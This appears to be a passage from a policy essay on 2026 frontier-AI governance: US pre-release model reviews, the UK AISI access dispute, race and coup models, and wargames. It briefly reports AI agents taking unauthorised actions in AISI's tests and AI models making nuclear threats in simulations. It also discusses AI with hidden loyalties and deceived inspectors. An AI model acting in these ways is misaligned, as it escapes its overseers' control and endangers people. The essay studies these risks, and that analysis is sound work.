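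That is hard to reconcile with what Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had written in June. He said his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A company also has good reason to go along with a voluntary process if the government can impose export controls on its products. The administration therefore probably did control the list, even if no law set out that power.

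Trump's allies disagreed about how far such control should go. Sacks had reportedly doubted Anthropic's capacity in April. In June, he warned that restricting access to American models could undercut the president's strategy for staying ahead in AI, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed on a framework for government reviews of new models. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026). The text was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then companies were eager to become trusted partners, but few people outside the administration understood the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion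 Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

When officials review advanced models under secret rules, nobody outside can check whether they are judging the risks or rewarding their friends. Reviewing every advanced model under known rules would be ordinary regulation, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the current system as de facto licensing that is voluntary "in name only".

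The review also applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This is odd if the aim is security, because there is at least as much reason to test downloadable models before release. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

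### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading companies voluntarily let it test their models before release. AISI evaluated Mythos Preview in April and helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that stage, Anthropic's decision could still have been an isolated case.

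On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American officials had finished their own tests first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

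It is not clear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, places the request before Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. The White House may have asked privately in August, or Anthropic may have guessed what officials wanted. Anthropic's announcement said only that the company was coordinating with the government to expand access to more domestic and international partners.

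The security argument is weaker here than it was in April, because AISI's job was to find dangers in the models and it did this well. In August its testers had caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the loss of access a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Each extra organisation with access does add some risk of a leak, and a government can reasonably want to protect its own networks first. But according to Kommersant, Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, which suggests that security was not the only motive.

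The administration reversed its decision in October. On the 11th the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. AISI's expertise may have given the Americans a reason to agree, much as British uranium had in 1947, but neither government has explained the reversal.

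Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he was cautious when asked whether the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" about that, he said, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Lord Cherwell had given Churchill much the same warning about uranium plants in 1941. News outlets do not appear to have reported another change to the arrangement by early December, though it is unclear whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1.

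Others doubt that Britain can rely on this access. Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A legal right to test would be harder for Washington to withdraw than access granted as a favour. But Britain could presumably enforce that right only against companies that wanted to do business there, and those companies might respond by launching their models elsewhere first.

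The McMahon Act of 1946 restricted atomic cooperation with Britain for 12 years, until Congress changed the law to let the United States share atomic secrets freely again. The administration withdrew its request about AISI within weeks without needing Congress to act, and it could make another just as easily.

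## Arguments about whether more capable AI would divide its holders

Britain regained early access to American models within weeks of losing it in 2026. If AI were improving much faster, a few weeks of exclusion could leave a partner permanently behind. People who study AI disagree about whether that risk would make holders more likely to turn on each other.

### When a short lead becomes a large one

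In Fearon's model, a group can survive a slow shift in power because the rising member can compensate the others step by step. Fast progress in AI would leave fewer steps in which to do this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) describes an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, because AI speeds up its own development.

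Suppose one holder stays three months behind another throughout. By Gan's formula, it trails by about 6 percent of the distance at month 6, but by about 51 percent when the leader finishes at month 18. Even if neither cheats, terms that seemed fair at month 6 may be worthless to the weaker partner a year later. Partners who review their agreement once a year could miss the whole change.

These timings are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumed that research becomes ten times as productive over that period. Slower progress would leave more time to bargain. The leader could also share its research as it goes, which would reassure a partner more than a promise about its later behavior.

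### Workers who never refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They focus mainly on coups against governments, so any conclusion about partners within a group of holders is an inference from their argument.

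Their first worry is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. Weaker partners have sometimes depended on such people. OpenAI's employees forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, and Soviet service chiefs reportedly agreed in 1991 to block the coup plotters' orders. If AI did these jobs, a partner being pushed out would have nobody to appeal to. The captains in Myerson's model could restrain a ruler only because the ruler needed them for the next battle.

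Forethought adds that a successful coup leader could replace even their closest allies with AI. This might deter some plots, because an ally who expects to be discarded has the same reason to refuse as the weakest member of Acemoglu and colleagues' trio. But the ally has to refuse early, while the plotter still needs their help.

AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive whose AI systems did the company's research could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on. Partners then could not safely trust a shared model, just as Crypto AG's customers could not safely trust their cipher machines. Each partner would have a reason to train its own model, and suspicion alone could end a joint project. In 2025, however, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult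 to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, and they expected detection methods to improve.

The remaining danger is that leaders might keep the strongest model for themselves on security grounds while partners and staff use weaker ones. Partners who cannot see the strongest model do not know how far behind they are. They may accept terms that leave them defenceless, or break up a fair partnership because they fear a lead that does not exist.

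All of this requires AI well beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and some of it also requires armies and governments to give AI important jobs. AI also need not be obedient. A system trained to refuse illegal orders might protect weaker partners better than a frightened officer would, if those partners had a say in its training.

### Why rivals cut corners

Holders who separate may start to race each other. The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*:

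1. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ, which chance determines, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1.
2. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team.

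Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/µ = 1/n. Each team therefore chooses

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1, along with the results of their formulas for better-informed teams.

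| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, although extra teams can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability.

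Holders can reduce enmity, which measures how much a member loses when a partner wins, by sharing the gains. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 agree that the winner will hand over a third of the prize. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, this is just enough to raise safety from 0.5 to 1, which doubles each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study promises to share very large profits. But the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce the agreement, and teams that foresee this will go back to cutting corners on safety.

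Gan models a similar contest in which three AI labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the main scenario, they devote half, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that served their joint interest would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab followed the rule, the others would reduce the share of computing power they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

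The starting risk of 75 percent is an assumption of the model. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 percent. When the starting risk is 75 percent, the wish to win explains about 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. When the starting risk is 25 percent, it explains 44 percent, and most of the rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

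### When fear of disaster restrains both sides

Selfish rivals can sometimes hold back without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of the safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can hold back together, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

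In that middle range, restraint fails if firms can hide their progress for too long. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. Safety advances half as fast, and both firms discount the future at 15 percent a year. If being ahead of safety carries a 5.5 percent annual risk of disaster, the formula implies that restraint survives only if each firm's progress becomes visible within about a year. If the risk is 7.5 percent, the delay can be up to about six years, because cheating is more dangerous for the firm that cheats.

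Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy does. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close has more reason to cut corners, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Openness therefore seems most useful to members who already have an understanding and can react when somebody breaks it.

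The disaster that Fudenberg and Koh describe hurts both firms. A weak holder may be more afraid that its partner will succeed in controlling the AI and use that control against it. That danger gives the partner no reason to slow down.

### How AI could hold a group together

AI could make cheating like Toshiba Machine's easier to catch. AI inspectors could read every log and purchase record but report only whether a partner had broken the terms, which would protect the partner's other secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection makes restraint possible in the middle range.

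But partners would have to trust the inspector, and the member with the best AI might be able to corrupt or deceive it. The partners would also need to agree on inspections early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for racers to cooperate on safety research.

A more ambitious idea is to have AI enforce the agreement. Holders could train a shared system to refuse any order that lacked the consent their charter required, including an order to remove that safeguard. A member who later wanted to break the deal would be unable to, which would solve the commitment problem rather than just make cheating riskier. Forethought recommends comparable rules to stop AI from helping with coups, and argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some technical limits.

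Such a system would still need joint control of its computers, because anyone who could retrain it could change the rules. Its charter would also have to cover events nobody foresaw. Strict enforcement would not have settled what Truman and Attlee meant by "full and effective cooperation".

AI might also produce so much wealth that half of it would be worth almost as much to a member as all of it. Suppose two members can divide a fortune equally, or one can try to take it all and end up with 1 unit if the attempt fails. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a member, trying to seize a fortune of 10 units makes sense only if the chance of success is above 70 percent. That threshold rises to 90 percent for 1,000 units and 95 percent for a million.

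The wealth argument works for members who want to be rich, but much less well for members who want to be stronger than each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is 1, a deal that strengthens both states equally makes neither more secure. The wealth argument is therefore more convincing for companies than for governments, though companies may care about control too, as OpenAI's founders did.

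### Wargames and experiments

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which four teams, playing two governments and two technology companies, compete to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team chooses policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

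Teams agreed to slow AI or develop it jointly in only a few games. When they did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Companies and governments mostly formed national blocs, but American companies often deceived their own government.

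Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and agreed on thorough verification. Hasty deals near the end usually failed. The facilitators also thought building up hacking power was more destabilising than building up armed forces, perhaps because teams could hide it.

These games are better evidence of how an agreement can fail than of how often one would. The three facilitators helped design the game and draw the lessons from it, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Teams also had victory conditions to pursue, and asking them in secret whether to comply encourages defection.

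Other exercises have involved more senior players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials acted as members of a cabinet, so the exercises were less suited to studying rivalry between holders.

The attacks by losing teams in Intelligence Rising fit an experimental result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind in a race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also considered their opponent's last move. Like the declining member in Fearon's model, a partner who is losing may be the most dangerous one, so a leader has a selfish reason not to let the others fall too far behind.

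Holders might leave some of these decisions to AI. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for an average of nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns a company more in the current round but makes it more likely to lose everything at the end. AI models followed more extreme policies in this game than people did. In simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always made nuclear threats, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warns against applying these results to the real world because the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation.

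### One holder, a few or many

If holders are likely to fight, it might be safer to have only one. Two people who worry about powerful AI debated this online in 2026, focusing on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that obeys whoever controls it.

One writer argued that a single ruler might be the least bad option, because most people wish others more good than harm and a ruler with no rivals would have no need to exploit anybody. The writer put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at between 1 and 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control. The writer also argued that if superintelligence were widespread, many people could invent new weapons or build even stronger AI, and the most ruthless might win. Preventing this would take constant surveillance, which would concentrate power anyway.

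The other side replied that people have usually suffered more under rulers who did not answer to them. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. A ruler could also choose an AI that flatters and lose touch with reality. If there were several rulers, competition would favour those who spent least on everyone else. If AI were widespread, defences would improve along with weapons, so other people's AI could stop most attacks.

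Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders could keep up with every new kind of weapon. Both writers would have preferred that nobody build such an AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

The writer who defended a single ruler thought a small cooperative group would probably be safer still, because one terrible member would be less likely to get full control. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each possible ruler has a 5 percent chance of being terrible. Terrible members could control a group of five that decides by majority only if there were at least three of them, and the chance of that is about 0.1 percent.

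There is a 23 percent chance that the group contains at least one terrible member. If such a member always won a split, the group would be safer than a single ruler only if its chance of splitting was below about 22 percent. If the winner was random, the group would be no more dangerous than a single ruler, however likely it was to split. The histories of Stalin and Gaddafi suggest that the winners are not random. The claim that a cooperative group is safer is therefore reasonable for a group with strong reasons to stay together, but calling the group "cooperative" assumes that it will stay together, which is the hardest part to establish.

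### What a member would gain by leaving

According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, check that their controls work, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the results.

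The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, although the audits could make AI safer. A company would gain little by leaving, mainly because the accord lets the companies compete over what matters most to them.

Wider access is a more demanding proposal. Forethought recommends sharing the most powerful capabilities among several independent organisations, so that no small group has sole access to them. If those organisations use a model on its owner's computers, they would lose access by leaving, but the owner can also cut them off. If they receive copies of the model, the owner cannot cut them off, but they need the owner less and any of them could leak it.

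Sharing research could remove much of the reason to race. In Gan's model, labs that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs would share more slowly and less completely, and sharing would also help foreign rivals. The labs would again face a prisoner's dilemma, since each would be tempted to read the others' findings and delay publishing its own.

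An international consortium would go further by merging the competitors. Suppose its four members would split a prize worth 100 equally. A member with a 30 percent chance of winning a race alone would gain by leaving, since 30 is more than its share of 25. But if the race carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, leaving would be worth only 15. The risk of disaster can therefore hold a consortium together if the members take it seriously. The strongest member has the most to gain from a race, so it would probably demand more than an equal share.

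Whether the holders divide also depends on what a departing member can take away. If all the computers are in one country, its government could seize them and dictate terms to the other members, as Cherwell feared with uranium plants. A consortium could divide its chips, data centres and specialists among the members so that none could carry on alone. The UKUSA partners depend on each other in a similar way. However, dividing them would let any member halt the project, and members with the essential parts could combine against one without them.

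A merger also gives someone inside the project more to gain by seizing it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge because fewer competitors usually means less pressure to cut corners. Forethought advises against centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary, because a leader who captured the only advanced project would have no equals to resist them. Both arguments seem sound, so a merger is easier to justify if reckless competition is the main danger and the members can keep control of whoever runs the project.

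### When a split helps outsiders

Outsiders may be better off if the holders quarrel. A united group can keep prices high, hide dangers or use its technology to dominate others. After a split, outsiders may be able to choose between suppliers, and former partners often reveal what they know about each other, as OpenAI's founders did in court. If the former partners remain about equally strong, each can also resist another's attempt to seize power.

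A split is more dangerous for outsiders if an accident would harm everyone, because the former partners may neglect safety to beat each other. It is also dangerous if it leaves one member in sole control, since the others may have been the only people able to restrain that member. If the split comes early, competition can give outsiders more choice while they still have time to prepare. Near the end of Gan's 18 months, when a three-month lead is half the remaining distance, the same split could decide who controls the technology.

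Members could also build separate systems while continuing to inspect each other and share safety research. Britain and the United States did something similar after 1948, when they ran separate bomb programmes but kept their joint committee. Their rivalry never became a race, but the separate programmes left the world with another nuclear arsenal.
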